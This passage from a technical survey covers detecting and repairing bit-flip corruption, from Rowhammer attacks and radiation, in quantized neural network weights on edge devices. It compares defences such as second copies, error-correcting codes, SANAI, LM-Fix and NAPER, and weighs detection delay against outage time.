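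The operating system could stop using the pages in which flips occurred. It would lose only 128 kilobytes of memory, because the attack used 32 pages of 4 kilobytes each. But the attacker would not soon run out of other vulnerable pages. On the test server, 64 megabytes of memory contained about 20,000 weak bits, and four pages were enough to flip at least one bit of ResNet-18's biases in nearly 99% or more of loads.

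Moving a model's weights within memory makes a carefully planned attack miss its targets. ObfusBFA, a defence by Yan and colleagues, does this by inserting dummy layers and neurons that shift the real weights to new positions each time the model loads, without affecting its answers. Ten chosen bit flips reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1%, while the protected version lost no accuracy. Thirty flips reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 85.4% to 82.5% with the protection and to 11.5% without it. Generating a new layout took about 0.2 seconds on average.

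ObfusBFA works because random flips in 8-bit weights rarely matter, so it does not help where they do. Yan and colleagues exclude attacks that flip arbitrary bits in weights or biases. Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer would therefore get past ObfusBFA, though they did not test it. Yan and colleagues also suggest changing the layout every ten minutes because Rowhammer can take hours. Finding weak memory may take that long, but an attacker who has already found it needs only half a minute. A device that uses both ObfusBFA and a hash must hash the real weights in a fixed order, without the dummy values, or every new layout will look like tampering.

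Keeping the attacker's memory away from the model's is more reliable. Abumandour and colleagues review the options:

| Defence | How it works | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ZebRAM | Puts unused guard rows next to every row of data | Up to 50% more memory |
| Citadel | Keeps the memory of different programs physically apart | 7.2% more memory on average |
| Random reuse of freed memory | Stops the attacker from choosing which memory the victim gets | Slower, more fragmented memory |
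| CATT, SoftTRR | Protect the operating system's own memory or page tables | Leave the model exposed |

They conclude that ZebRAM and Citadel would both stop CoarseHammer, but this conclusion too is based on how the defences work and has not been tested. A camera that runs only its manufacturer's software gets the same benefit without an added defence, as long as nobody breaks in. On a shared edge server, the operator can stop all untrusted programs, reboot, load the model, and restart the programs one at a time. If the bit flips resume, the most recently restarted program is the most likely cause.

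### Alarms that force endless reloads

An attacker who cannot ruin the model's answers may still be able to keep the device out of service by triggering repeated repairs. A full hash raises an alarm for any flipped bit, even a harmless one. If a reload takes 15 seconds and the attacker needs 30 seconds after each reload to flip another bit, the device is out of service for a third of the time. Signing the reports prevents strangers from faking alarms, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the alarms are real. Nobody seems to have tested a repair system for neural networks against it.

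Repeated installation can also permanently damage the device's flash, because writing each new copy wears the flash. Microcontroller flash often withstands only about 10,000 erasures, so a device that reinstalled its model every minute could reach the limit in a week. Reloading the model from flash to DRAM is harmless, so the device should first hash the file in flash and download a new one only if the file is damaged.

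Changing the response as alarms recur is a safer way to stop the loop than setting a fixed limit on repairs. A fixed limit would let the attacker learn how many alarms it takes to make the device stop repairing and keep using a corrupted model. After one alarm, the device can patch the affected block, which interrupts service only briefly. After a second alarm within the hour, it can restart with all untrusted programs switched off. If the flips continue, the cause is probably faulty hardware or an attacker with deeper access, and the device should stay in its fallback mode until a person has looked at the evidence.

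## When can the device repair itself?

A device can repair its model without the cloud if it still holds enough intact information to work out the original weights. A complete second copy is always enough. Error-correcting codes need much less space but can restore only a limited number of bits. Some methods merely estimate a damaged weight's original value.

### A second copy in flash

Reloading the model file from flash undoes a bit flip in DRAM, so the device needs another source only when the file itself is damaged. The simplest remedy is to keep a second copy in a part of flash that ordinary software cannot write to. For ResNet-18, the copy takes another 11.7 megabytes. The copy adds nothing to inference time, works with any model and restores every bit, including the biases and scale factors.

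A phone or vehicle computer has gigabytes of flash and can easily store a backup copy of the model, but a microcontroller often lacks the space. In the Brussels attestation design, a second slot halved the space for the model. Devices with two update slots already have room for a backup, but after an update the spare slot holds the old version. To use that slot as a backup, the device must overwrite the old version with a copy of the new model, and then it can't return to the old version by itself.

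Two copies are enough because the reference values show which one is good. Without reference values, the device would need three copies and a majority vote. If it has a hash for each block of 4,096 bytes, it can also combine the good blocks from two damaged copies. If ten random blocks are bad in each copy of ResNet-18, the chance that at least one block is bad in both is about 3%.

An attacker who can write to both copies defeats this scheme. A hardware latch like CIDER's, or a secure world that controls all flash writes, as in Lazarus, makes such an attack much harder. If the flash chip fails, the device loses both copies.

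### An intact copy in working memory

Reading a file back from flash interrupts inference. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this on devices with a graphics unit by keeping an intact copy of the weights in the main processor's memory. When the graphics unit finishes a layer, a separate copying circuit sends that layer's weights back to the main processor. The processor compares them with the intact copy while the next layer runs. If they differ, *SAVE* restarts inference from the damaged layer.

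SAVE also protects intermediate results, which no stored copy can replace. NVIDIA's Orin, a chip for vehicles and robots, has about 6 megabytes of memory that Zheng and colleagues treat as free of bit flips. Passing the whole calculation through this memory would make inference more than 1,000 times slower. SAVE therefore analyses the model in advance and gives priority in this memory to values in which a flip could do unnoticed harm. The other values stay in ordinary memory, where SAVE ignores flips too small to matter and detects many larger ones with a range check, such as a negative value in an output that must lie between 0 and 1. If the range check cannot settle whether a value is correct, the main processor recalculates it at lower precision.

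SAVE added 8% to inference time on average, while doing every calculation three times would triple it. It maintained accuracy with about 4,000 simulated bit flips. The design assumes that no flips occur in the main processor's memory, which is questionable on the Orin because the main processor and the graphics unit share the same DRAM. The intact copy there would need ECC or its own hash.

Comparing the weights would work equally well for a quantized model. Analyzing intermediate results transfers less well because it relies on the structure of floating-point numbers. An 8-bit result normally uses most of its range, so a range check would catch few errors.

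### How a code finds a flipped bit

An error-correcting code adds a few parity bits, calculated from the data, so that only some bit patterns are valid. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) uses the classic Hamming code for 4-bit weights, which stores each weight in seven bits so that any two valid patterns differ in at least three of them.

In this code, a weight of 5 is stored as 0101110. If the first bit flips, the device reads 1101110, which is not a valid pattern. Only one valid pattern differs from it by a single bit, so the device restores the 5. If the first two bits flip, the device reads 1001110. The nearest valid pattern is now 1000110, which stands for −1, so the device sets the weight to −1 without detecting that the repair is wrong.

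In general, if any two valid patterns differ in at least d bits, a device can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, or detect up to d − 1 errors if it doesn't try to correct any. ECC memory typically uses d = 4 and protects larger blocks, usually 64 bits with eight parity bits, which takes 12.5% more storage instead of the 75% in this example. Zheng and colleagues put the slowdown at 2% to 3%.

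DeepNcode uses codes to make attacks harder, not to correct errors. Velčický and colleagues examined 3,700 attacks on 8-bit models and found that 80% of the changes affected the top bit. They therefore store weights that differ only in the top bit as patterns that differ in as many bits as possible. Turning 5 into −3 takes one flip in ordinary 4-bit storage but seven in the seven-bit code. For 8-bit models, DeepNcode increased the number of flips an attack needs by 11.3 to 12.4 times but used at least 50% more memory.

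An attacker who accepts a wrong value other than −3 needs fewer flips. Turning 5 into −8, which is a bigger error, takes only three flips in the seven-bit code. These counts assume that the device treats every invalid pattern as an alarm. If it corrected such patterns instead, two flips would be enough to change a weight, as in the example above. DeepNcode is therefore better suited to detection, and the device still needs a clean copy for repair.

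### Hiding the parity inside the model

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra storage by keeping the parity in the model's own weights. The developer first flips random bits in one layer at a time and measures how much accuracy falls. SANAI then protects the top bits of the weights in the most sensitive layers, usually three or four bits per weight, and writes the parity into low-order bits of weights in the least sensitive layers. In the simplest version, each parity bit replaces the lowest bit of one weight, so a 5 might become a 4.

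SANAI scrambles the parity with a secret key, making the parity useless to anyone without the key. It also uses the key to shuffle the protected weights before dividing them into groups, each with its own parity. The shuffling is essential against targeted attacks, which concentrate their bit flips in a few places and can cause more errors there than the code can correct.

Rahaman and colleagues showed this by using a gradient-guided search to choose 500 flips, which reduced the accuracy of a ten-class ResNet-18 from 95.1% to 10.1%. The code could correct up to four errors in each group of 24 weights. When neighbouring weights shared a group, 22 groups had more than four errors and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. When the weights were shuffled across groups, the same flips caused at most three errors in any group, and SANAI restored accuracy to 94.9%.

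SANAI protected only 10% of the weights in this test, so it could not repair damage to the rest. On a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, it restored accuracy to 75.4% after 100 flips. After 500 flips, it corrected every protected group, but accuracy was only 1.5% because the attack had also damaged unprotected layers. EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, ended at 10.3% accuracy on ten classes, even with a stronger code.

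Repair also depends on coverage in language models. Ten bit flips in one layer ruined Llama-3-8B. SANAI repaired all of the damage when it protected 30% of the weights, but none of it at 20%, because the protected weights no longer included the attacked layer. An attacker who works out which layers are protected could target the others, much as with HASHTAG.

Within the protected layers, the language-model version is guaranteed to correct any attack that flips only top bits, however many it flips, because each group has 12 weights and the code corrects 12 errors. This guarantee holds only if the parity is intact.

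SANAI encodes only the 8-bit weights, and the paper does not mention biases. It would therefore leave CoarseHammer's damage in place.

Rahaman and colleagues also designed a hardware checker for a small accelerator with an 8 × 8 grid of arithmetic units. The checker detects any single flipped bit in any weight as the accelerator loads it. It adds 0.41% to the accelerator's area, though this figure comes from a circuit design, not a finished chip. The checker only reports the error, and software has to correct it. A version that corrected errors in hardware would have needed a 140-kilobyte buffer, as large as the whole test model. That version also silently miscorrected 47% of blocks that contained one more error than it could correct.

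The checker covers every weight, but the correcting code covers only the sensitive layers, so the device will sometimes detect damage that it can't repair from the parity.

### Can SANAI tolerate 12% bit errors?

Rahaman and colleagues report that SANAI keeps accuracy within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of the bits are wrong. Such error rates could occur in memory that runs at very low voltage to save energy. Some models lost more accuracy, including ViT-B/16, a larger image classifier, which fell from 85.6% to 77.9%.

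The tests use a code that can correct 12 errors in each group of 48 protected bits and their parity. At an error rate of 12%, the 48 bits contain about six errors on average. They contain more than 12 in only about one group in 290, so the code can repair nearly every group.

This calculation assumes that no errors hit the weights that carry the parity. Rahaman and colleagues state this assumption and argue that low voltage and Rowhammer cause localized errors. However, localized errors could fall on the parity as easily as on the protected layers, and random errors would hit both. If the 88 parity bits listed for each group had the same error rate, the expected total would be about 16 errors, which is more than the code can correct.

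The 48 protected bits and 88 listed parity bits add up to 136, but the underlying code has only 127 bits, of which 77 are parity. The other 11 parity bits are probably padding. Reserving seven bits for each correctable error and rounding up to whole bytes gives 88. The same rule gives the 32 bits listed for the weaker code, which needs only 28. If this is right, the expected number of errors is about 15 instead of 16, which is still too many.

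One of the paper's tests also applies errors to the layers that carry parity. At a 12% error rate, ResNet-18 with ten classes still reached 89.3% accuracy, or 78.8% if the parity was stored in order instead of scattered. By the calculation above, around three quarters of the groups should have been beyond repair, so the high accuracy is hard to explain. Scattering the parity should also make no difference when errors are random and independent, because it does not change how many errors each group receives.

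The claim is easier to accept at an error rate of 6%. A group would then have about eight errors, including those in the parity, and ResNet-18 kept 93.9% accuracy in the same test.

The amount of hidden parity raises another doubt. In the tests with 1,000 classes, SANAI typically protects four bits in about 40% of the weights. With 88 parity bits for every 48 protected ones, the parity fills about five of the eight bits in each remaining weight. That can move a weight by up to 16 steps, far more than the paper's stated limit of one step. Changes this large would normally reduce accuracy, yet ResNet-50 shows almost no loss. Independent tests should therefore measure the encoded model's accuracy before adding errors.

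### Calculating the original weights from the others

*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds the redundancy into the weights as ordinary numbers. The developer adjusts the weights slightly so that they satisfy a set of equations, and a damaged weight breaks some of these equations.

Take the four weights 5, −3, −9 and 7. They add up to 0, and so do the same weights multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and 4:

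5 − 3 − 9 + 7 = 0

1 × 5 + 2 × (−3) + 3 × (−9) + 4 × 7 = 0

If a bit flip changes the −3 to 125, the first sum becomes 128 and the second becomes 256. The first sum gives the size of the error. The second is twice as large, so the error is in the second weight, and subtracting 128 restores the −3.

Lu and colleagues locate many errors at once by using hundreds of equations with random multipliers. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, then searches for the smallest total change to the weights that makes all the equations true again. This normally recovers the original weights if only a few are damaged. Some equations also apply to the layer's outputs, so summing the outputs can reveal a fault in the calculation itself.

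Lu and colleagues tested the method on the 5,120 weights in the last layer of an image classifier. Accuracy remained stable with up to 210 damaged weights. The method also handled 210 damaged weights in a separate test on the first layer of a digit classifier, a layer with about 200,000 weights. The equations can include biases, which SANAI leaves out.

The tests used real-valued weights, though, and rounding them to 8-bit integers would break the equations. A developer could try to choose integers that satisfy the equations, but one of them sets the last weight in each column to the negative of the sum of up to 255 others, and that value may not fit in 8 bits. Linear programming also takes more computation than decoding a binary code. For a small device with a quantized model, a second copy is simpler.

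### Estimating damaged weights

In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) repair damaged weights only approximately. They train the network so that the weights feeding each neuron follow a fairly smooth pattern made up of at most 32 cosine waves. A weight that differs sharply from the pattern is probably damaged, so the device estimates its original value from the other weights. In a row of 10, 12, 14, −110 and 18, for instance, it would replace −110 with a value near 16. The device applies the same test to each layer's sums, which can reduce the effect of a damaged bias.

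The tests used six small networks that predict a number, such as a house price, with 18,000 to 70,000 parameters each. Simulated radiation flipped single bits and runs of neighbouring bits. The repaired network typically tolerated 2.04 times as many flips as an unprotected one before its error rose by 5%, while ECC allowed 1.62 times as many. For a 50% rise in error, repair allowed 1.96 times as many flips and ECC only 1.07, because many blocks then contained more flips than ECC could correct. When flips were rare, ECC left less error than repair did.

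The repair mainly finds flips in the top bit. After allowing for false alarms, it detected 77% of these but only 4% of flips in the next bit. It also flagged 9% of intact rows. In most cases it at least doubles the arithmetic, and a developer cannot add it to a finished model without retraining. The special training raised the error on one task by 12% even without faults.

Ma and Bloom present the method as a way to postpone a reload from a golden copy. In low Earth orbit, at one flip per million bits per day, they estimate that one network's error would rise by 5% in 6.0 years with the method, compared with 1.7 years without it. That network started out 12% worse, however, so the longer interval may not be worthwhile. At the same flip rate, memory would take more than 300 years to reach the 12% bit error rate in SANAI's tests. Ma and Bloom see no need for their method in aircraft or equipment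 on the ground.

### What the device can and cannot restore

RADAR zeroes weights and BARE-AI resets outliers, and both repairs are also approximate. An exact repair restores the original bits, so the model matches its reference value again. The table compares the methods in this section.

| Method | Restores exactly | Restores approximately | Needs a clean copy from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
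| Second copy in flash | Any damage to the working copy or main file | – | Damage to the same block in both copies |
| ECC memory | One flipped bit per block | – | Two or more flips in a block |
| SAVE | Weights, while its own copy is intact | Intermediate results, apart from very small errors | Damage to its own copy |
| DeepNcode | Nothing, if used to detect attacks | – | All detected damage |
| SANAI | Top bits of weights in sensitive layers, within the code's limit | Accuracy, if the remaining errors do little harm | Lower bits, other layers and biases |
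| Real-number correction | A limited number of damaged weights; not tested on quantized models | – | Heavier damage |
| Self-healing network | – | Weights that stand out from the pattern | Accumulated damage |

For a device with enough flash, the second copy is the best choice, since it repairs the most kinds of damage and adds almost no overhead while the model runs. Codes are more useful when there is no room for a copy, or when bits flip so often that the device would spend much of its time reloading. A device can also combine the two by first correcting what it can from the parity, then hashing the whole model and reloading the second copy if the hash doesn't match the reference value. With SANAI, the developer has to compute the reference value after hiding the parity, because hiding it changes the weights.

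The device still needs the cloud for repair when an attacker has replaced every local copy of the model. A code can then detect that the parity doesn't match, but it cannot reconstruct a model that is no longer on the device. The developer also has to supply a new model if the approved one had a backdoor or a mistake.

The device should also report successful local repairs to the server, because frequent repairs can indicate a failing memory chip or an attack in progress.

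## How long does a corrupted model run, and how long is service interrupted?

Exposure time is how long a device uses a corrupted model's outputs. It starts when a weight changes and lasts for the detection delay plus the time the device needs to contain the damage, for example by discarding the model's answers. Outage time is how long the normal model is out of service because the device has stopped it or is repairing it. It includes the time to report the alarm, authorize a repair, transfer and verify the data, and reload the model.

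A design can often shorten one of these times only by lengthening the other. Suppose a camera detects a flipped bit after 5 seconds and then needs 95 seconds to obtain and install a clean model:

| What the camera does | Exposure | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the model as soon as the alarm sounds | 5 s | 95 s |
| Keeps using the corrupted model until the clean copy is ready | About 100 s | About 1 s |
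| Checks the whole model before releasing each answer, and stops at an alarm | None | 95 s |

Checking before every answer delays each one, even when nothing is wrong. For ResNet-18, the delay would be about 35 milliseconds at the hashing speed estimated earlier.

A backup model makes an outage less harmful, but it doesn't shorten the outage, because the normal model is still out of service.

### Checking part of the model at a time

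When a device hashes only a portion of the model with each inference, as described earlier, the size of the portion determines the detection delay. If the model has B blocks and the device checks k of them per inference, one pass takes B/k inferences. A flip can survive for almost a full pass, or the device can find it almost at once. If flips are equally likely at any moment, the delay is

longest delay ≈ B/k inferences

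average delay ≈ B/(2k) inferences

ResNet-18 has about 2,900 blocks of 4,096 bytes. If the camera checks 29 of them, or 1% of the model, with each inference, a full pass takes 100 inferences. At 10 inferences a second, the camera detects corruption after at most 10 seconds and 5 seconds on average. It therefore gives an average of about 50 answers with a corrupted model before it detects the corruption.

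The longest delay also equals the time needed to hash the whole model divided by the share of processor time spent on hashing. If a full hash takes 35 milliseconds, limiting the delay to 10 seconds uses 0.35% of the processor's time and limiting it to 1 second uses 3.5%, whatever the frame rate.

The device catches an attack sooner if it flips several bits at once. If n bits flip in random blocks, the device reaches the first of them after an average of 1/(n + 1) of a pass. For the 13 flips that ruined ResNet-18, that is 0.7 seconds. A single flip in a bias can do as much damage as those 13, so the device should check all the biases with every inference.

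A fixed order has the drawback that an attacker who knows it can aim for blocks the device has just checked. The device can choose the order secretly instead, at the price of a longer delay:

| Order of checking | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every pass | 5 s | 10 s |
| A new secret order for each pass | 5.8 s | 20 s |
| Random blocks for each inference | 10 s | No limit; 1% of flips last more than 46 s |

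With a new order for each pass, a block may come first in one pass and last in the next, so a flip can go undetected for nearly two passes. Choosing blocks independently for every inference is worse, because the device checks some blocks repeatedly while leaving others unchecked. The fixed order is best against random faults, but a new secret order for each pass is better against an attacker who can time flips.

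### Why a pass shorter than the attack is not enough

CoarseHammer takes 24 to 32 seconds from start to finish on a server, which Abumandour and colleagues compare with 66 to 96 seconds for an earlier attack. A 10-second pass is shorter than either, but it may not detect the attack in time, because the weights are still intact while the attacker prepares and a pass that finishes then finds nothing. Exposure begins when the first harmful bit flips, and the detection delay depends only on when the device next checks the block containing that bit.

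Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, argue that a device can check less often because Rowhammer is slow. They note that each flip often takes tens of thousands of row openings, and that the first attack on a graphics card spent 30 hours on each section of memory. But an attacker who already knows the weak cells can skip most of that work, and a slow attack doesn't make the model's answers any safer once the bit has flipped.

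The attacker can also start again after each repair. Suppose the bits flip 28 seconds after every reload, the device needs 5 seconds to detect the change, and each reload takes 0.6 seconds. The model is corrupted about 15% of the time and out of service about 2%. If the device checked the attacked tensors with every inference, the corrupted share would fall to about 0.3%, but the interruptions would continue until someone removed the attacker.

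### How often to check for accidental faults

Random bit flips cause damage by accumulating, so the device has much more time to respond. Scrubbing is the regular rewriting of memory from a clean copy, and Ma and Bloom judge their self-healing network by how much it extends the interval between scrubs.

At an assumed rate in low Earth orbit of one flip per million bits per day, the 93 million weight bits of ResNet-18 would collect about 93 flips a day. In tests by Rakin and colleagues, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so one scrub a day would be enough for the weights. A full hash would raise an alarm about every 15 minutes, nearly always for a harmless flip. Scrubbing on a schedule therefore makes more sense in orbit than stopping the model at every alarm.

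Even there, the biases need more frequent checks. ResNet-18 has about 186,000 bias bits, and one of them would flip roughly every five days. In the ten-class version of the network, one random flip in a high-precision tensor typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points. A satellite that scrubbed only once a day could therefore give useless answers for hours, unless it also checked the biases with every inference.

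### Holding back the answer until the check has passed

LM-Fix removes exposure for every fault it detects. After the language model produces an answer, the system runs a fixed test text through the model and compares the values in its last layer with stored ones. If they match, the system delivers the answer. Otherwise, it repairs the model and processes the request again.

Tahmasivand and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times in each of ten models. With a test text of 200 tokens, LM-Fix detected 91% to 99.8% of the flips and increased running time by 1% to 7.7%. It detected the largest share in the one model with 8-bit integer weights, where the overhead was 1.4%. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions.

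The overhead is low because one test covers a whole answer of up to 200 tokens. An image classifier gives its answer in a single run, so a test run for every image would roughly double the computation. Holding back the answer also prevents chatbot users from reading the text as the model generates it.

The repair recalculates up to 50 damaged parameters per layer from stored sums, in much the same way as the equations in the previous section. It needs 1.9% to 5% more memory and was over 100 times faster than reloading the model from disk or a server. The researchers expect it to help most on edge devices that have no local copy of the model and an unreliable connection, but they measured the speedup on a server with an A100 graphics card.

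If a fault keeps returning, LM-Fix alerts an administrator so that the system doesn't repair itself forever. Until someone responds, the outage continues.

### How long the transfer takes

On a slow connection, the length of the outage depends mostly on the size of the download. The times below illustrate this for ResNet-18 and include only the transfer, not round trips to the server or verification.

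| Repair | Data | At 50 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 11.7 MB | 31 min | 94 s | 4.7 s |
| Ten blocks of 4,096 bytes | 41 KB | 6.6 s | 0.33 s | 0.02 s |
| Ten groups of 512 weights | 5.1 KB | 0.8 s | 0.04 s | 0.002 s |

Reloading the whole model from local flash at 20 megabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds and needs no connection.

For the small patch, the other steps take far longer than the transfer. The estimates here assume that signing the report takes 0.23 seconds, as on the microcontroller in the VECODI tests, and that the device needs two round trips of 0.2 seconds each. Hashing the repaired model adds 0.035 seconds, and running ten test images adds one second. The outage then lasts about 1.7 seconds with a patch of ten groups, compared with 1.6 seconds for a local reload followed by the same checks. If the device downloads the whole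 model instead, the outage lasts about 95 seconds. A faster connection would hardly shorten the outage with a patch, but skipping half the test images would save half a second.

A patch that replaces only the flagged groups will sometimes leave a corrupted weight behind, because RADAR missed an average of 0.4 of ten bit flips in ResNet-18. The device detects this when it hashes the whole model at the end, and it must then find the remaining bad blocks or download the whole model.

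These totals assume that the server approves the repair automatically. If a person must approve it and takes ten minutes to respond, the difference in time between a patch and a full download is unimportant. The owner can avoid most of this delay by approving in advance any repair that restores the installed version, and requiring a person's approval only for new versions.

An attack on many devices at once can also overload the server. Sending the full model to 10,000 cameras over a shared connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 16 minutes, but sending each camera ten groups would take less than half a second.

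### A day without a connection

Suppose the camera loses its connection just before a bit flips and gets it back a day later. With a clean copy in flash, the outage still lasts about 1.6 seconds. Without one, it lasts a day plus the download time. If the camera kept using the corrupted model after the alarm, it would produce 864,000 unreliable answers during that day. For a device that is often offline, a local copy therefore shortens outages much more than a faster connection would.

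If an attacker has replaced the local copy too, the device has to work without its normal model until the connection returns.

A recovery timer can reset a healthy device during a long disconnection. With CIDER's timer, a device needs a fresh ticket from the server to avoid a reset. If the timer runs for 12 hours and the connection is down for 24, the device will reset. A longer timer prevents this but gives malicious software more time to run.

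### What the device can do during an outage

Stopping the model is the simplest response and the right one when no answer is better than a wrong one. But a hash also raises an alarm for a harmless flip. If corrupted answers cost w per second, an outage costs o per second and the change is harmful with probability p, stopping pays when

p × w > o

If only one flip in 100 does real harm, stopping the model makes sense only when wrong answers are more than 100 times as bad as no answers. A camera that counts shoppers would probably keep running, but a vehicle's pedestrian detector should stop. If there are signs of an attack, the chance that a flip does real harm is much higher.

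Setting the flagged groups of weights to zero keeps the model running without a download, but its accuracy then depends on the size of the model and of the groups. Li and colleagues found that the small classifier ResNet-20, which had 90% accuracy before the attack, reached 81% after ten bit flips and zeroing with groups of 8 weights, but only 61% with groups of 32. ResNet-18 lost much less accuracy with groups of 512, because each group is a smaller part of the model. Zeroing weights does not repair a corrupted bias.

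A small backup model avoids this uncertainty because the developer can test it in advance. Of the classifiers Abumandour and colleagues used, ResNet-8 has 77,700 parameters and ResNet-18 has 11.2 million. On the same ten classes, ResNet-8 was right 78% of the time and ResNet-18 was right 96% of the time. At 8 bits per weight, ResNet-8 takes up roughly 80 kilobytes and could stay in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer cannot attack. The backup needs its own reference value, and the device should check the backup against that value before switching over.

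Sending the inputs to the cloud keeps the full accuracy but requires a good connection. The self-healing edge prototype in *From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) took a median of 0.96 seconds to move its work to the cloud, and about 1.31 seconds at the 95th percentile. The camera then has to keep sending images. If a compressed image takes 20 kilobytes, a 1 Mbit/s connection can carry about six a second, leaving no capacity to download the clean model. The owner may also have chosen an edge device to keep such images private.

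A person can take over if one is available and has enough time to understand the situation. The alarm has to reach that person directly, because a changed icon on a screen is easy to miss.

The choices below are a judgement based on what a wrong or missing answer would do on each device:

| Device | Right after the alarm | Until the repair is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Security camera | Keep recording, and mark recent results as doubtful | Use zeroed weights or a backup model, then analyse the recording again |
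| Vehicle | Discard the answer and rely on other sensors or a backup model | Slow down and hand over to the driver, or stop in a safe place |
| Medical monitor | Alert the staff and show the raw signals | Use simple alarm limits for pulse and oxygen, with staff watching more closely |

The camera keeps its inputs, so it can undo much of the harm by running them again on the repaired model. If it checks the blocks in a fixed order, the damaged block was intact one pass earlier, and only the last 10 seconds of results are in doubt. The 100 images from that period take up about 2 megabytes.

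A vehicle has no such second chance. At 30 metres per second, it covers 150 metres during an average exposure of 5 seconds, but only about one metre during a full hash of 35 milliseconds. The check therefore has to come before the answer. Sending images to the cloud would be a poor substitute for the normal model, since the vehicle would cover about 29 metres during the median switch alone. The vehicle also cannot simply hand over to the driver, who may need several seconds to take control.

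A medical monitor must never go silent without alerting staff, because they may take silence to mean that the patient is well. Zeroing weights is also a bad choice here, because it creates an untested model, and overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether that model still recognizes a rare, dangerous heart rhythm. Simple limits will cause more false alarms, but staff already know how those limits behave.

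### Keeping inference on time during a repair

Some systems repair one model while another runs inference, so they neither stop completely nor fall back on a weaker model. *NAPER* (Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for devices like outdoor surveillance cameras, which can miss an occasional deadline but should not stop for long.

NAPER runs two models with the same structure but different weights. The developer trains them separately, and the device averages their answers, which is usually more accurate than using either model alone. The device also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding weights. If one model has a weight of 5 and the other a weight of 7, the stored sum is 12. If a bit flip turns the 5 into −123, the two weights add up to −116 instead of 12. The device then uses a checksum for each model to find which one has changed, and calculates 12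 − 7 to restore the 5.

If the check finds a fault just before an image is due for processing, the device uses the intact model instead of the damaged one. It then repairs the damaged model in the time left before the next image. If that time is too short, it finishes the repair after processing later images.

Rajagede and colleagues tested NAPER on a Jetson Nano, a small edge computer, with 50 images at four per second and five random injections of bit flips. The test also covered four other methods, two of which appear in the table for comparison:

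| Method | Missed deadlines | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| NAPER | None | About 201% |
| Three copies of one model | None | 200% |
| Checksum, then reload from disk | Some | 1.6% to 1.8% |

In a separate speed test with bit flips, NAPER was 40.7% faster than three copies, which leaves time for the device to run larger models. With a limit of 200 milliseconds per image, NAPER reached about 74% accuracy on a task with 100 classes, compared with about 67% for three copies and nearly 75% for an unprotected model.

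The deadline favoured the method with three copies, because the researchers set it to that method's longest observed run time. With a looser deadline, reloading from disk might never have missed it. Tripling memory use is hard to justify for a camera that loses a few frames after a rare fault. NAPER is more attractive when faults are frequent or every frame matters, and its higher accuracy helps even without faults.

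NAPER can repair a layer only if the flips have damaged just one of its three sets of numbers, which are the two models and the sums. At the highest fault rate tested, one bit in 100,000, flips spread evenly over all three sets would rarely damage only one. The largest layers of these networks have 36,864 weights, so even at 8 bits per weight each set would receive about three flips. The good results at that rate probably mean that each injection hit only one set. An attacker would not limit the flips to one set, and the tests covered only random flips.

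*MILR* (2020) is an earlier self-healing method that checks the model periodically and recalculates damaged weights from the relation between a layer's inputs, weights and outputs. According to Rajagede and colleagues, this uses all of the device's computing power and stops inference until it finishes. They could compare MILR with NAPER only on a two-layer network, because MILR is difficult to apply to larger ones. In that comparison, NAPER kept its speed when bits flipped, while MILR slowed down considerably.

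### Warning other machines

On a production line, stopping one corrupted model may not be enough, because other machines act on its answers. *Beyond Histotrust* (Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert, 2026) compares the time a device needs to detect flipped weights and warn other devices with the time an attack needs to affect the model's decisions. The attacker in this study flips the bits by sending many very small messages, which a network monitor can overlook.

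The experiment used HistoTrust, a platform from the French research institute CEA-Leti. It records the behaviour of AI systems on a blockchain, a shared log that no single participant can rewrite. CEA-Leti's *HistoTrust* (2026) describes a demonstrator in which circuit boards stand in for industrial robots and analyse pre-recorded images.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the experiment, each device hashes its model at every inference and compares the result with a reference value in TrustZone. If they differ, the device sends a signed message to a blockchain program that alerts the other devices. Detecting the first flip took 3.2 milliseconds, and alerting the other devices took 2.4 to 7.4 seconds. These figures are second-hand, and the 3.2 milliseconds may not include the wait for the next inference.

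If the figures are right, the warning takes at least 750 times as long as the detection. At ten answers a second, the other robots could receive 24 to 74 wrong answers before the alert reached them. The corrupted device should therefore stop sending answers, or mark them as invalid, as soon as its check fails. The blockchain is then useful mainly as evidence when machines from several companies work together and no company wants to rely on another's records. An ordinary network message would probably reach the other robots sooner than the blockchain alert.

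### From the flip to restored service

No published study seems to measure the whole loop for a quantized model, from a bit flip through detection, reporting and repair to restored service. Researchers have timed the separate parts on different hardware, so adding up their results would give a misleading total. In the heat-exchanger test, for example, recovery took about four seconds but involved no server. CIDER's tests included a server and took 15.6 to 30.2 seconds with a small patch, but they began with a restart instead of a corrupted weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues list measuring the time to repair a model after a targeted attack as future work.

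Darvishi's prototype comes closest. It monitors the sensors, the model's confidence, the processor, memory, power and network, and estimates which of five causes explains a problem: a failing sensor, unfamiliar data, a cyberattack, a hardware fault or overload. It then chooses a remedy, such as resetting the accelerator or moving work to the cloud, and checks whether it worked.

The system attempted a repair in 86.8% of the cases that called for action, and 92.4% of those attempts succeeded, so it fixed about 80% of these cases. It passed on 9.8% of them because the uncertainty was too high or it had no safe remedy. A less cautious version attempted more repairs and, by the same calculation, fixed about 82%. But 4.3% of its attempts only appeared to succeed, compared with 1.1% for the cautious version. A repair that falsely appears successful ends the outage but starts a new period of exposure,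 so the cautious version is probably better for a device whose wrong answers can hurt someone.

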